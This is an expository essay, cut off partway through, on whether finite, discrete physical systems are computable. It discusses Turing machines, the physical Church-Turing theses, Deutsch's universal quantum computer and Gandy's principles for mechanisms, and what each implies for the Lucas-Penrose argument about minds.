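# Whether every finite, discrete physical system is computable, and what follows for the Lucas-Penrose argument about minds

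## What it means for a physical system to be computable

A physical system is computable if a computer program could, in principle, work out what the system will do. As far as anyone knows, falling stones, pocket calculators and the orbits of the planets are all computable. Whether everything in nature is computable is an open question. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that one universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. People often also credit him with the related claim that an ordinary computer can calculate the behaviour of any system that is suitably finite and discrete. A discrete system jumps between separate states, like a light switch, rather than varying continuously, like a dimmer. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks the human brain is not computable.

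Penrose builds on the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that no program can match what human mathematicians understand. Penrose also takes understanding to be the work of a physical brain, so he concludes that something in the brain's physics does what no program can reproduce. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, treat this as a serious hypothesis about physics for which nobody yet has any empirical evidence. If every physical system is computable, and the mind is something a physical system does, then Penrose's argument contains a mistake. The significance of this conditional depends on what "computable" and "finite" mean, and both words are harder to define than they seem.

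### Turing machines and the halting problem

The standard meaning of "computable" comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936). A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite set. A scanner reads one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing modelled the device on a clerk doing sums on paper. He also described a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine whose rules are written on its tape. A modern laptop is close to a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

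A function on the whole numbers is computable if some Turing machine, started with any whole number on its tape, eventually stops with the function's value for that number on the tape. A real number is computable if a machine can print its digits one after another to any length, as it can for π. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* gives a version of this definition that is more convenient for physics. A number *r* is computable if one program produces a sequence of fractions x₁, x₂, x₃, … that converges to *r*, and another program *d* gives the rate of convergence, so that |r − xₙ| < 1/2ᵐ whenever n ≥ d(m). Without *d*, someone reading the fractions could not tell how close they were to *r*.

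Most functions are not computable, for a simple reason of counting. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all the programs in a list: first, second, third. No list can hold all the functions on the whole numbers, because there are too many of them. The best-known example of a function that falls outside is the halting problem, which asks of any program and any input whether the program eventually stops or runs for ever. (Most people credit the problem to Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), it originated with Martin Davis in the early 1950s.)

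No program can solve the halting problem. If a program H did, it would take any program and input and always stop with the correct verdict, "halts" or "runs for ever". We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program *p* and runs H to determine what *p* does when given its own text as input. D loops for ever if H's verdict is "halts", and stops if the verdict is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's verdict says it does. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H does not exist.

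In 1939 Turing imagined an "oracle machine", a Turing machine with an added basic operation, the "oracle", that solves problems no ordinary Turing machine can solve. Copeland and colleagues explain that these machines form an endless hierarchy. A machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem still cannot decide which machines of its own kind halt. Deciding that takes a stronger oracle, and the same limit applies to machines with that oracle, and so on. Copeland later coined the broader term "hypercomputer" for any system, real or imagined, that computes something no Turing machine can.

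Hypercomputers are logically possible. Suppose a machine does its first step in one minute, its second in half a minute, its third in a quarter, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two minutes. It writes "0" on an answer square and starts running the program in question. If the program stops, the machine changes the "0" to "1". After two minutes, the square shows whether the program halts. Nobody thinks such a machine could run on real hardware, but the obstacle is physical. The proof above is about Turing machines and does not cover every conceivable device.

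### A thesis about people and three about matter

People often blur this point by appealing to the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936. Their thesis concerns what a person can calculate by rule. According to it, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by an effective method, meaning a finite set of exact instructions that the person can follow with pencil and paper, in finitely many steps, without insight or ingenuity. The evidence for it is very good. Logicians have tried to define calculation by rule precisely in many ways, and every attempt has picked out the same class of functions.

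None of that evidence is about what physical objects in general can do. Yet the philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it follows "trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference on the ground that Church's and Turing's arguments give no support at all to a claim about simulating physical systems. This seems right, and it lets Penrose accept the full Church-Turing thesis without giving up any of his position. An effective method excludes insight by definition, and he thinks insight is what mathematicians have and machines lack.

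The relevant claims are versions of the physical Church–Turing thesis. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini 2011) distinguished a modest version from a bold one, and Copeland and colleagues added a "super-bold" version.

The modest version covers only physical systems that compute. It says that a Turing machine can compute any function that such a system computes. Every computer anyone has built so far fits. A counterexample would look something like the machine that Copeland and Shagrir describe, in which one computer works forever on whether a given program ever halts. Because gravity or motion can stretch time, the whole of that endless computation lies in an observer's past after an hour. If the observer has received a signal by then, the program halts; otherwise it never will. Physicists and philosophers dispute whether such a machine is physically possible.

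According to the bold version, which also covers systems that are not computers, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. On most views the planets are not computing anything, but a program can calculate Mars's position on a given date to within a kilometre, or to within a metre with more work and better data.

The super-bold version covers every question about a system's behaviour, including questions about its entire future. One example is whether the solar system is stable, meaning that there is some distance the planets will never exceed. A program that can calculate their positions for any single date cannot settle this by checking dates one by one. The super-bold version implies the bold one, which implies the modest one.

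Penrose has to deny the bold version. Refuting the super-bold version would not be enough, because an ordinary computer with unlimited memory would already refute it. A program can reproduce each step such a computer takes, but no program can determine in every case whether it will halt. A system's behaviour can therefore be computable from one moment to the next even if no program can answer every question about its whole future.

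The modest version also raises the question of what counts as computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) lists conditions, including that users can read the inputs and outputs without error, choose the input, and repeat the run. Even with such conditions, the term is loose. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) shows that the same physical system can often count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer maps its states onto inputs and outputs. The dispute over Penrose depends on whether a program could reproduce what brains do, not on whether brains compute.

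The mapping still has to be restricted. Suppose someone lays out a row of pebbles and labels the *n*th pebble "yes" if the *n*th program halts and "no" if it doesn't. The row "solves" the halting problem, but only because the labels already contain the answers. Deutsch requires that the labels used to compare a machine with a physical system be finitely specifiable. Ruling out the pebble example also requires that they be computable.

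### Why "finite" needs care

Take a box with three lamps, each on (1) or off (0). A clock ticks, and at each tick the lamps change according to a fixed rule. There are eight possible states, so eight lines describe the box completely:

| Lamps now | Lamps after the tick |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 011 | 111 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 111 | 110 |

A Turing machine that holds this table can predict the box's state at any future tick. Starting from 001, the lamps run through seven states and return to 001, so after a million ticks (one more than a multiple of seven) they show 010. The machine can also answer questions about the box's whole future. For example, a box that starts from 001 will never go dark, because 000 isn't in the cycle. Any eight-state box must repeat a state within eight ticks, so a program can always settle such questions by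 running the table until a state recurs.

The box is computable whatever mechanism is inside it. There are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, ways to fill in the right-hand column of the table, and for each of them there is a Turing machine that contains the completed table. The mechanism could be clockwork, a quantum process, or even an oracle for the halting problem. Suppose the lamps show a number from 0 to 7 in binary, and at the next tick the last lamp is on if the program with that number halts and off if it doesn't, while the other two are always off. This box is still computable because its table has eight lines and some way of filling them in is correct, though perhaps nobody knows which. A system is computable if the right program exists, whether or not anyone could identify it.

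A deterministic system with finitely many states and finitely many inputs is trivially computable, whatever the laws of physics are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to Turing's clerk. If only finitely many of the clerk's states of mind matter, and the clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once, then a finite table captures everything the clerk will do, however remarkable those states of mind may be. Gödel objected that the number of distinguishable states of mind might grow without limit, because the mind is "not static, but constantly developing".

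This makes one reading of the claim about finite, discrete systems trivially true. The claim has content only if it covers more than a single finite table can hold, which it could do in a few ways. The system might accept an unlimited range of inputs, as in the halting problem for all programs rather than just eight. It might run forever with a growing memory, so that it never has to return to an earlier state. Or the claim might be about a family of systems that a single program must handle.

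An infinite family of systems can be uncomputable even if each system in it is computable. An example is an endless row of boxes with one lamp each, where the lamp on box *n* is lit exactly when the *n*th program halts. Each box is computable on its own, since either "print 1" or "print 0" describes it correctly. But no single program can take *n* and return the state of box *n*, because that program would solve the halting problem. Whether a family is computable also depends on what the program is given. If the description of each box already includes its table, the program can just copy out the answer. So the question should be whether a program can work out what a system will do from an ordinary physical description of its parts and how they fit together.

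Everything one mathematician writes down in a lifetime is a finite list, so a program exists that prints it. The list is computable for the same trivial reason as the three-lamp box. Penrose's claim is therefore false unless it is about what mathematicians could do in principle, over an unlimited range of problems.

### Exact copies, close copies and speed

By Deutsch's strict definition, a machine perfectly simulates a physical system if some program makes the two give results with identical probabilities whenever they are prepared in corresponding ways and corresponding quantities are measured. A Turing machine cannot do this even for a pendulum as classical physics describes it. The pendulum can start at any angle in a continuous range, but there are only countably many finite inputs that can be written on a tape, so nearly all starting angles have no input to represent them.

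That failure would make almost everything in classical physics non-computable for a reason with no special connection to minds, and most later writers have relaxed the standard. Copeland and Shagrir's bold thesis requires simulation to any specified accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) restates Deutsch's principle with approximate rather than perfect simulation, and adds that the simulation should be efficient.

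Simulation to any precision is still a demanding test, because a program given a description of the system and an allowed error must return the system's behaviour to within that error, however small it is. If a rough likeness were enough, the claim would again be empty. Addition of continuous quantities is computable in this sense. Two lengths may both be non-computable numbers, meaning that no program can print all their digits, but knowing each to within half a millimetre is enough to get their sum to within a millimetre.

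Some systems double small errors at every round, so predicting *k* rounds ahead takes roughly *k* extra binary digits of information about the starting state. This makes forecasting harder, but such a system is still computable, because a program can calculate how many digits it needs and read that many. Computability would fail only if no program could calculate how many digits are enough, or if computable starting conditions led to non-computable results.

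Systems that involve chance need a similar allowance. Suppose a detector writes 1 for each second in which a radioactive sample decays and 0 for each second in which it doesn't. If it ran forever, almost certainly no Turing machine could print its record, because there are vastly more endless records than programs. Some philosophers count this against the bold thesis. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody can use the detector to get the answer to a question. Quantum theory also gives only probabilities for what the detector will record. If a program can calculate those probabilities to any precision, it seems fair to call the detector computable. For a system that involves chance, then, "simulation to any precision" means calculating its probabilities to any precision.

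Whether a system is computable does not depend on how fast a Turing machine can simulate it. Computer scientists have a much stronger conjecture about speed, the extended Church-Turing thesis, which says that a job taking any other device time T takes a Turing machine at most Tᵏ, for some fixed *k*. Quantum computers may well refute that, because they can do certain calculations far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. They would still not be hypercomputers. Deutsch was explicit that his quantum computer computes no function on the whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot, given enough time and tape. The amount needed can be enormous. A box with 300 lamps is computable even though its table needs 2³⁰⁰ lines, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

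## Deutsch's case: one quantum computer can simulate every finite system

Deutsch's principle is that a "universal model computing machine operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". Deutsch thought this claim about nature was implicit in the Church-Turing thesis. He proposed to interpret Turing's functions that "would naturally be regarded as computable" as the functions that some real physical system could compute. He argued that quantum theory, unlike classical physics, is compatible with the principle.

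Finitely realizable systems include any object on which someone could do an experiment. The computer can be an idealization with unlimited memory, but it has to operate by finite means. Deutsch's definition of that phrase resembles the conditions that the logician Robin Gandy had set for discrete machines in 1980. The machine works in steps, and no step is shorter than some fixed minimum time. In any one step:

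- only a finite part of the machine changes;
- the change depends only on the state of a finite part of the machine;
- a finite string of symbols is enough to specify the rule for the change.

A Turing machine meets these conditions, but the imaginary machine that finishes infinitely many steps in two minutes does not, because its steps have no minimum duration.

A perfect simulation must match the probability of every possible measurement result exactly, and Deutsch did not count a close approximation as success. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate even a classical pendulum, because the pendulum has more possible starting angles than there are finite inputs. Deutsch took this failure as one reason to look for a quantum machine, but said the more urgent reason was that classical physics is false.

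### Why Deutsch calls it an empirical principle

No single experiment could refute the principle. A universal machine has infinitely many programs, so nobody could try them all on a system that seemed to resist simulation. Deutsch compares the principle to the third law of thermodynamics, according to which no finite process can cool a system to absolute zero. No single experiment could refute that law either, because no thermometer of finite accuracy could show that a system was at exactly zero rather than slightly above it. Physicists test such principles through other theories. If a theory that contradicts a principle survives severe tests, they have reason to give up the principle.

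Deutsch's later paper *Constructor Theory* (2012) illustrates this with beta decay, a kind of radioactivity. In the 1920s the decaying nucleus seemed to lose more energy than its products carried away. Wolfgang Pauli preserved the conservation of energy by suggesting that an unknown particle carried the missing energy, and the particle soon explained other observations too. Physicists abandoned a different principle, the symmetry between left and right called parity, when other experiments on beta decay contradicted it.

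Theories that go beyond Turing machines can be testable in the same way. Deutsch imagines one which predicts that a certain device will report, within a fixed time, whether any given program halts. If an ordinary computer runs a program and it halts after the device has reported that it never will, the theory is wrong. The theory would also need more ordinary predictions that could support it, but it would not be contradictory. Deutsch also argues that calculators work because the laws of physics happen to allow objects whose behavior matches addition and multiplication, and that under other laws those operations might not have been computable.

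### The universal quantum computer

A qubit is a quantum system that gives 0 or 1 when measured. Its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for each result, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that result. Amplitudes of 3/5 and 4/5, for example, give 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel one another. As long as nobody measures the qubit, each step of its evolution multiplies the list of amplitudes by a unitary matrix, a table of numbers that keeps the total probability at 1 and has an inverse that undoes the step.

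Deutsch's universal quantum computer, Q, has a finite processor and an endless tape of qubits, of which it only ever uses a finite part. In each step the processor interacts with one qubit and moves at most one place along the tape. Q can do everything a Turing machine can, and it has eight further operations that act on a single qubit. These operations use an angle that is an irrational multiple of π, so repeated rotations by that angle never return to the same position and eventually come arbitrarily close to every angle. By combining the operations, Q can bring one qubit as close as desired to any state.

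Deutsch extended this to any finite number of qubits by induction. Every unitary operation has special states that it changes only by a phase, meaning it multiplies all of a state's amplitudes by the same number of size 1. Q takes each special state in turn, converts it into the state in which every qubit is 0, applies the right phase, and converts it back. Q can do this as accurately as desired, but not perfectly.

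Shi (2002), in *Remarks on Universal Quantum Computer*, objected that Deutsch had not finished proving that the required programs exist, or shown that his way of joining programs end to end was valid. Fouché, Heidema and colleagues (2007), in *Universality and programmability of quantum computers*, added that a set of parts for building any machine is different from a single machine that can imitate all the others. The best result they found was a theorem by Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani that one machine can imitate any quantum computer with a finite description, but only to within a chosen error and for a number of steps fixed in advance. Fouché and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown an exactly universal quantum machine to exist. This gap in the theory of quantum computers matters less for the dispute with Penrose, where simulation to any precision is enough.

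### How noise makes the simulation perfect

Deutsch's step from close to perfect simulation depends on noise. By the third law of thermodynamics, no finite process can remove all of a system's disorder, so no real system is completely isolated from its surroundings. A list of amplitudes for the system alone then gives the wrong probabilities, so physicists use a density matrix, ρ, instead. For one qubit, this is a two-by-two table whose diagonal entries are the probabilities of 0 and 1. The other two entries measure how much the two possibilities can still interfere with each other. For a perfectly isolated qubit with equal amplitudes, all four entries are ½. Noise shrinks the off-diagonal entries towards zero, and at zero the qubit behaves like a tossed coin.

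Over a time T, the system's dynamics turn the density matrix ρ(0) into ρ(T) = $ρ(0), where $ is Deutsch's symbol for a larger table of numbers. For a qubit, twelve real numbers are enough to specify $, so each conceivable process corresponds to a point in a twelve-dimensional space, and all the conceivable processes together form a solid body. Noise-free evolution lies on the surface of this body. Since the third law rules out noise-free evolution, Deutsch concludes that all the processes that can really happen lie strictly inside. They form an open set, in which every point has some room around it in every direction.

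Q can carry out some of these processes exactly. These are dense, meaning that some of them are as close as we like to any given process. Q carries out the others by choosing at random between programs for the ones it can do exactly. For example, suppose Q has exact programs for flipping a bit with probability 0.70 and with probability 0.71, but none for 1/√2, which is 0.70710678…. If Q runs the 0.71 program with probability 0.710678… and the 0.70 program otherwise, it flips the bit with probability exactly 1/√2.

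This works for any value that lies between two values Q can produce exactly. It would fail for a system that flipped every time if Q could only approach that behaviour, because an average of probabilities below 1 is always below 1. The third law prevents this by keeping real systems away from such extremes. When the behaviour takes twelve numbers to describe instead of one, Q mixes thirteen processes that surround the target and that it can carry out exactly. The same reasoning covers every system with a finite-dimensional state space, meaning one that a density matrix of finite size can describe.

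The mixing probabilities must be exact. Q gets them from its program, which can include a qubit with amplitudes cos θ and sin θ. Measuring that qubit gives 0 with probability cos²θ, and θ can be any angle. Deutsch's programs therefore include a continuum of quantum states, whereas a Turing machine's programs are finite strings of symbols.

This notion of a program is generous, because most angles have no finite description. The third law, which guarantees that the simulated system is noisy, would also prevent anyone from setting a real qubit to exactly θ. Deutsch can allow exact angles because his universal machine is an idealized model. Fouché and colleagues allow only computable amplitudes, since no others have finite descriptions, so they get simulation to any chosen precision rather than exact simulation. Deutsch accepts that quantum theory satisfies the strong form of the principle only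 if the third law is true. He suggests that physicists might treat the principle as more fundamental than the third law and derive the law from it.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that the principle is compatible with quantum theory. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) points out that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, and that one version may be true while another is false. In 1985 Deutsch left open whether his principle holds in nature, though he cited Jacob Bekenstein's work on black holes as a sign that a bounded region has only finitely many distinguishable states.

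### What carries over to Turing machines

A Turing machine cannot produce quantum randomness, but it can calculate the probability of each outcome. If every entry in a system's matrices is a computable number, the machine multiplies the matrices using enough digits and squares the magnitudes of the resulting amplitudes. *Feynman Meets Turing* (Böck, Boche and Fitzek, 2026) includes multiplication among the computable operations on such matrices. *Towards A Theory Of Quantum Computability* (2015) concludes that each step of a quantum Turing machine with computable amplitudes is also computable.

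Rounding errors stay under control. Suppose that U is the true matrix and V is the rounded one that the program uses. Fouché and colleagues give the bound

|P_U − P_V| ≤ 2‖U − V‖,

where P_U and P_V are the probabilities of any given result under the two matrices and ‖U − V‖ measures how far apart the matrices are. Over many steps the errors at most add up. To be within a thousandth after a million steps, a program for one qubit needs matrix entries correct to about ten decimal places.

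A qubit starts in state 0, with amplitudes (1, 0). At each step, its amplitudes change from (a, b) to (3a/5 − 4b/5, 4a/5 + 3b/5).

| Step | Amplitude of 0 | Amplitude of 1 | Probability of measuring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 0.64 |
| 2 | −7/25 | 24/25 | 0.9216 |
| 3 | −117/125 | 44/125 | 0.1239 |

Each step turns the pair of amplitudes through about 53 degrees. That angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the qubit never returns exactly to an earlier state, although measuring it has only two possible results. A finite table of states, like the one for a box of lamps, could not describe it, but a program can still calculate the probabilities at any step. Fortnow, in *One Complexity Theorist's View of Quantum Computing*, reports that the entries 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 and ±1, which include the fractions in this example, are enough for everything that quantum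 computers can do efficiently.

The simulating program cannot always check that the description it receives is of a possible system. This follows from a proof by Böck and colleagues that no program can list all the valid descriptions of computable unitary matrices and nothing else. The simulator still gives correct answers whenever its input does describe a possible system.

The same kind of calculation explains why Q computes exactly the same functions on the whole numbers as a Turing machine. *Using biased coins as oracles*, by Ord and Kieu, describes the method for machines that toss coins. A Turing machine follows every branch of the computation, keeps a running total of the probability of each output, and stops when one output passes the required threshold. To simulate Q, it tracks amplitudes instead. The exact angles in Q's programs don't affect which functions it can compute, because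 a tiny change in the program's state makes only a tiny change in every output probability. A program with a rational approximation to θ therefore computes the same function.

Simulating a quantum computer on a Turing machine takes a lot of time and memory. A system of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) accordingly describes the resources needed as exponential.

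### A constant that is not computable

The argument so far assumes computable constants, but the mathematics of quantum theory does not require them. Srikanth notes in *Computable Functions, the Church-Turing Thesis and the Quantum Measurement Problem* that one can write down quantum operations that would contradict the Church-Turing thesis if anyone could implement them.

Suppose a magnetic field turns a qubit steadily, like the hand of a clock, at *f* turns per second, where *f* is between 0 and 1. An experimenter can choose the measurement so that the result 0 is more likely while the hand is in the first half of the dial and 1 is more likely while it is in the second half. Let *f* be 0.1011… in binary. After one second the hand is in the second half, because the first digit is 1. After two seconds it has made 1.011… turns, so it is 0.011… of the way around the dial, in the first half,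 because the second digit is 0. After four seconds the third digit determines which half the hand is in, after eight seconds the fourth digit does, and so on.

Now let the *n*th digit of *f* be 1 exactly when the *n*th program halts. A program that could predict this qubit at all times would solve the halting problem, so the qubit's behaviour over unlimited time is not computable, even though it obeys a simple law. No program can compute even its probabilities after one second to every requested precision. Prediction is easy for limited purposes, since a program containing the first fifty binary digits of *f* would give the hand's position to within about a thousandth of a turn for some 35,000 years.

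The digits are hard to extract. Waiting for the *k*th digit to appear takes about 2ᵏ seconds of undisturbed rotation, and noise will normally disrupt the rotation long before then. The alternative is to measure many freshly prepared qubits after the same short time and estimate the probability from the proportion of 1s. Ord and Kieu show that 2^(j+2k−2) tosses of a biased coin are enough to find its bias to within 1/2ᵏ with at most a 1/2ʲ chance of error, so the number of trials grows as 4ᵏ. At a million trials per second, and with less than a one per cent chance of error, finding the bias to within 1/2¹⁰ takes about half a minute, to within 1/2²⁰ just over a year, and to within 1/2³⁰ more than a million years.

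*Polynomial time quantum computation with advice* gives a similar limit for quantum computers with arbitrary amplitudes. If the running time is bounded by a power of the input's length *n*, the information hidden in the amplitudes is equivalent to between about log *n* and (log *n*)³ bits of outside advice.

Ord and Kieu also observe that a bias chosen at random is non-computable with probability 1. However, a constant is useful as an oracle only if it contains the answers to some problem and someone knows which problem, and random digits do not meet that condition. Ord and Kieu think it unlikely that an experimenter could give qubits a bias that does, because of the control this would require over both the apparatus and the noise. Fortnow says that putting hard problems into the amplitudes of a quantum computer "feels like cheating", since whoever builds the machine has to know the answers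 already. This objection is fair when an engineer chooses the constant, but it would not apply if the constant occurred in nature.

Deutsch considered this possibility in 1985, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who had shown how the first few digits of a single physical constant might hold the answers to all the "interesting" undecidable questions of a formal system. Deutsch calls it a fallacy to object that nobody could ever check these answers. He argues that people trust calculators because they trust the physical theory behind the design, not because they have checked the answers, since checking only compares one machine with another.

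Leshem (2006), in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, attributes almost the opposite view to Deutsch, that testing such a claim is hopeless. Leshem's own theorem concerns a black box that supposedly prints a particular non-computable number digit by digit. After each digit, a program must guess whether the box is genuine, and it may revise its guess any finite number of times. Leshem proves that no program can settle on the right answer for every possible box. In the case of the halting problem, if the box wrongly reports that a program never halts, running that program will eventually expose the mistake, but no finite run will expose a wrong report that it halts. The theorem shows that a non-computable constant is harder to confirm than Deutsch's remarks suggest. It does not refute his point, because his confidence would come from a theory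 that had passed other tests and not from the digits alone.

### How Deutsch's conjecture differs from his principle

Deutsch conjectures that a Turing machine can compute any suitably finite and discrete system. He states his principle without mentioning Turing machines, and in the 1985 paper he denies that they can satisfy it. Later writers often treat the conjecture and the principle as the same claim. Leshem includes "a universal Turing machine" in the principle, and Wolpert and Korbel list a "Church-Turing-Deutsch-Wolfram thesis" according to which a Turing machine can simulate every physical system.

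The principle could be true while the conjecture was false. For example, Deutsch's proof applies to the qubit whose frequency encodes the halting problem if a little noise is added. For any given length of time, Q has a program that simulates this noisy qubit perfectly, because the program can contain an exact, non-computable angle, but no Turing machine can calculate the same probabilities to every precision. The principle could still be true even if someone discovered a device that solved the halting problem, provided that some more powerful universal machine, also operating by finite means, could simulate the device. Conversely, the conjecture could be true of finite, discrete systems while other systems violated the principle.

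The conjecture follows from the principle only if we also assume that the constants, the rules and the starting states are all computable. Without that assumption, the principle does not rule out the kind of non-computable physics Penrose needs. This matters for a familiar argument, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) sets out and rejects: the brain is a finitely realizable system governed by quantum laws, so by Deutsch's principle it can in principle be simulated. Even if this is right, the simulating machine is Q, which has a continuum of programs. The argument applies to ordinary computers only if the brain's physics involves nothing non-computable, which is the point in dispute.

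### Whether the principle underlies the Church-Turing thesis

Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, accepts that the principle holds in quantum mechanics but denies that it underlies the Church-Turing thesis. Turing was asking what a person can calculate by following rules. Church's version of the thesis did not convince Gödel, who accepted it only after seeing Turing's. Timpson thinks the decisive part of Turing's paper was its argument that the machines capture what a human calculator does, which a principle about every physical system cannot establish.

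Timpson also argues that physics alone cannot settle what counts as a computation. Physics determines which states of a machine can follow which, but mathematics determines whether a sequence of states is a computation, and of what. On his view, the abstract universal machine defines computation, so it can necessarily perform every computation. A claim that experiments could overturn cannot replace that definition.

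Timpson is right about what Turing was doing, but his point about definitions is weaker. He grants that if computers in suitably warped spacetimes could decide the halting problem, "we must extend our notion of what can be computed", which would mean changing the definition to fit the physics.

Deutsch uses the term "the mathematicians' misconception" for the view that logic alone settles what counts as proof or computation. *Constructor Theory* compares this view to Kant's certainty about the geometry of space, which general relativity overturned. If a physical process could reliably establish a truth that no Turing machine can prove, someone with the misconception would refuse to call the result a proof. Deutsch sees no good reason to refuse.

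Deutsch (2018), in *The Mathematicians’ Misconception*, traced the dispute back to his 1985 paper. A referee insisted that Turing's word "naturally" referred to mathematical intuition, not nature, so Deutsch agreed to call his own claim the "Turing Principle". When Deutsch later argued in Oxford that Turing's conjecture could only follow from physics, Gandy, who had worked with Turing, stood up and called it "a load of rubbish". Deutsch still maintains that Turing meant what physical objects can compute, since human clerks are physical objects. Timpson calls the equivalent move in the 1985 paper a play on words, and it does seem strained as a reading of Turing, because a clerk following rules is a very particular kind of physical object.

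In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch also changes the principle itself to "a computer capable of simulating any physical system is physically possible", given an unlimited supply of extra memory. The 1985 version required only an idealized model. He strengthened it because a Turing machine might be able to simulate a world in which nothing could compute that world's laws. He thinks our world does contain objects that can compute its laws. He has also relaxed the standard of simulation to "arbitrary accuracy short of perfection", which removes the need for exact angles and for the argument from noise.

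In the 2018 talk, Deutsch says that he proved Turing's conjecture from quantum theory in 1985, with the quantum computer in place of Turing's machine. In the 1985 paper, he claimed only that the principle is compatible with quantum theory. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, a reprint of Quanta's 2015 column, says that nobody had yet derived an approximate and efficient version of the principle from the laws of physics, partly because no accepted theory yet combines quantum mechanics with gravity.

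Quantum computers and Turing machines compute the same functions on the whole numbers, which some people take as proof that mathematics had fixed the limits of computation all along. Deutsch's best reply is that we know of this equivalence only from quantum theory, which he expects a better theory to replace. If he is right, the limits could change with the next theory, and nobody can rule that out by studying Turing machines.

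## Gandy's case: discrete machines with local causes are computable

Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, published the strongest theorem supporting Deutsch's conjecture in *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980), before Deutsch proposed the conjecture. Gandy set out four principles for machines that move in separate steps from one definite state to the next, and proved that a machine which obeys them can compute only what a Turing machine can.

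Gandy thought the computability of discrete machines needed its own proof because Turing's 1936 argument depends on human limitations, such as a clerk's writing only one symbol at a time. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computation* quotes Gandy's point that a machine might print "an arbitrary number of symbols simultaneously".

Gandy replaced the clerk's limitations with two assumptions about physics. The machine's basic parts cannot be smaller than some fixed size, and no change can spread through the machine faster than light. Together these assumptions limit how much can affect a part in one step. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if a step takes that long, nothing further away can affect the part. If no part is smaller than a cubic millimetre, a sphere of that radius holds at most about 113 million parts. That limit stays the same however large the machine becomes.

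### The four principles in the Game of Life

Gandy wanted his principles to cover the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. The game is played on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. All the cells update at once.

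Here are three live cells in a row, in bold. The number in each cell is its count of live neighbours.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | **1** | **2** | **1** | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

B2 and D2 die, C2 survives, and C1 and C3 come to life, so the row becomes a column. One step later it is a row again. Other patterns grow without limit, and some very large ones behave like universal Turing machines.

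Gandy's first principle sets the form a machine's description must take. The machine has a set S of possible states and a rule F that turns each state into the next, so from a starting state x₀ it goes to F(x₀), then F(F(x₀)), and so on. In Life, a state is a pattern of live and dead cells. Formally, each state is a "hereditarily finite" set, meaning a finite collection whose members are either basic parts or finite collections built in the same way. The names of the parts must make no difference, so if someone renames the cells but keeps the same neighbours, the pattern has to evolve as before. This prevents anyone from hiding the answers to the halting problem in the names.

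The second principle, limitation of hierarchy, allows a machine to grow without limit but not to keep adding levels of nesting. In a computer, for example, circuit boards contain chips, which contain transistors. Formally, a fixed number limits how deeply the sets that describe the machine's states can be nested. One can describe a Life pattern as a list of pairs of neighbouring cells, so a bigger pattern needs a longer list but no deeper nesting.

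The third principle, unique reassembly, is that any state can be taken apart into pieces of limited size, drawn from a limited number of types, that fit back together in only one way. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, compares this to a model construction kit, except that the pieces may overlap. In Life the pieces can be pairs of adjacent cells, such as "alive, dead" or "alive, alive". Two pairs that share a cell join at that cell.

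The fourth principle is local causation. Whether a Life cell is alive at the next step depends only on the cell itself and its eight neighbours, so a change a hundred cells away takes at least a hundred steps to affect it. In general, one must be able to assemble the next state from overlapping regions, each of which depends only on a region of limited size in the present state. There can be any number of these regions, but only finitely many kinds.

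In *Human and Machine Computation*, Szabo says that Gandy's analysis uses only the limit on speed, and that the minimum size merely justifies describing states by finite sets. Copeland and Shagrir derive local causation from both assumptions, which seems right because without a minimum size, infinitely many parts could fit within reach of a single cell.

### How a Turing machine keeps up

A cell and its eight neighbours can be alive or dead in 2⁹, or 512, combinations, so a table with 512 lines describes all of Life's "physics". As with the box of three lamps, some Turing machine contains this table whatever its entries are.

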